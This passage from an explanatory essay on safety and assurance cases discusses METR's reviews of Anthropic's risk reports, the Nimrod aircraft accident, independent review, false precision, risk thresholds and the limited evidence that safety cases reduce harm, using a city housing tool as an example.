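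METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

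The October review was itself limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

### Objections and replies

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. BAE had also left open about 40% of the hazards on its list.

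The usual answer is to have an independent reviewer challenge the argument. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not done the job properly. A reviewer needs time, access and a reason to look for faults. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has suggested that authors should try to show that a system is unsafe, rather than that it is safe.

Access to evidence is a particular problem when the developer holds the evidence and pays for the argument. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers at least know that the evidence is missing, because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026)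 wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work.

Another objection is false precision. An author could give every claim a probability and multiply them, as in the calculation above, but nobody knows that the chance of a faulty label is 10%. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. Recording doubts in words avoids false precision but makes the doubts harder to combine, because it isn't obvious what follows from one claim that is "unlikely" and another that is "somewhat likely". Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to verify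 or disprove. On this view, evaluators should concentrate on producing better evidence before they try to verify safety cases.

There is also no agreed threshold for "fair enough" or "low risk". Writing one down in advance helps, but people may still disagree about whether a system has crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

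For the housing tool, a named official should therefore make the final decision. The city's head of housing could accept the 5-point limit in a signed statement that lists the remaining doubts and the conditions that would end the approval early. Applicants would then have someone who has to defend the limit, although the signature wouldn't make 5 points the right choice.

### Do assurance cases reduce harm?

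There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Britain's offshore industry became safer after Piper Alpha, and supporters give safety cases some of the credit. But the government also moved enforcement to a different regulator and required new emergency valves on pipelines, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety cases. A bad safety case failed to prevent the Nimrod accident, and may even have made people less alert.

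There are no accident figures to compare for AI. Kim and colleagues say that a real test of their method would be a randomised study over several years, in which some organisations use it and others carry on as before. For the housing tool, such a study would have to count the people who lose their homes and never enter a shelter.
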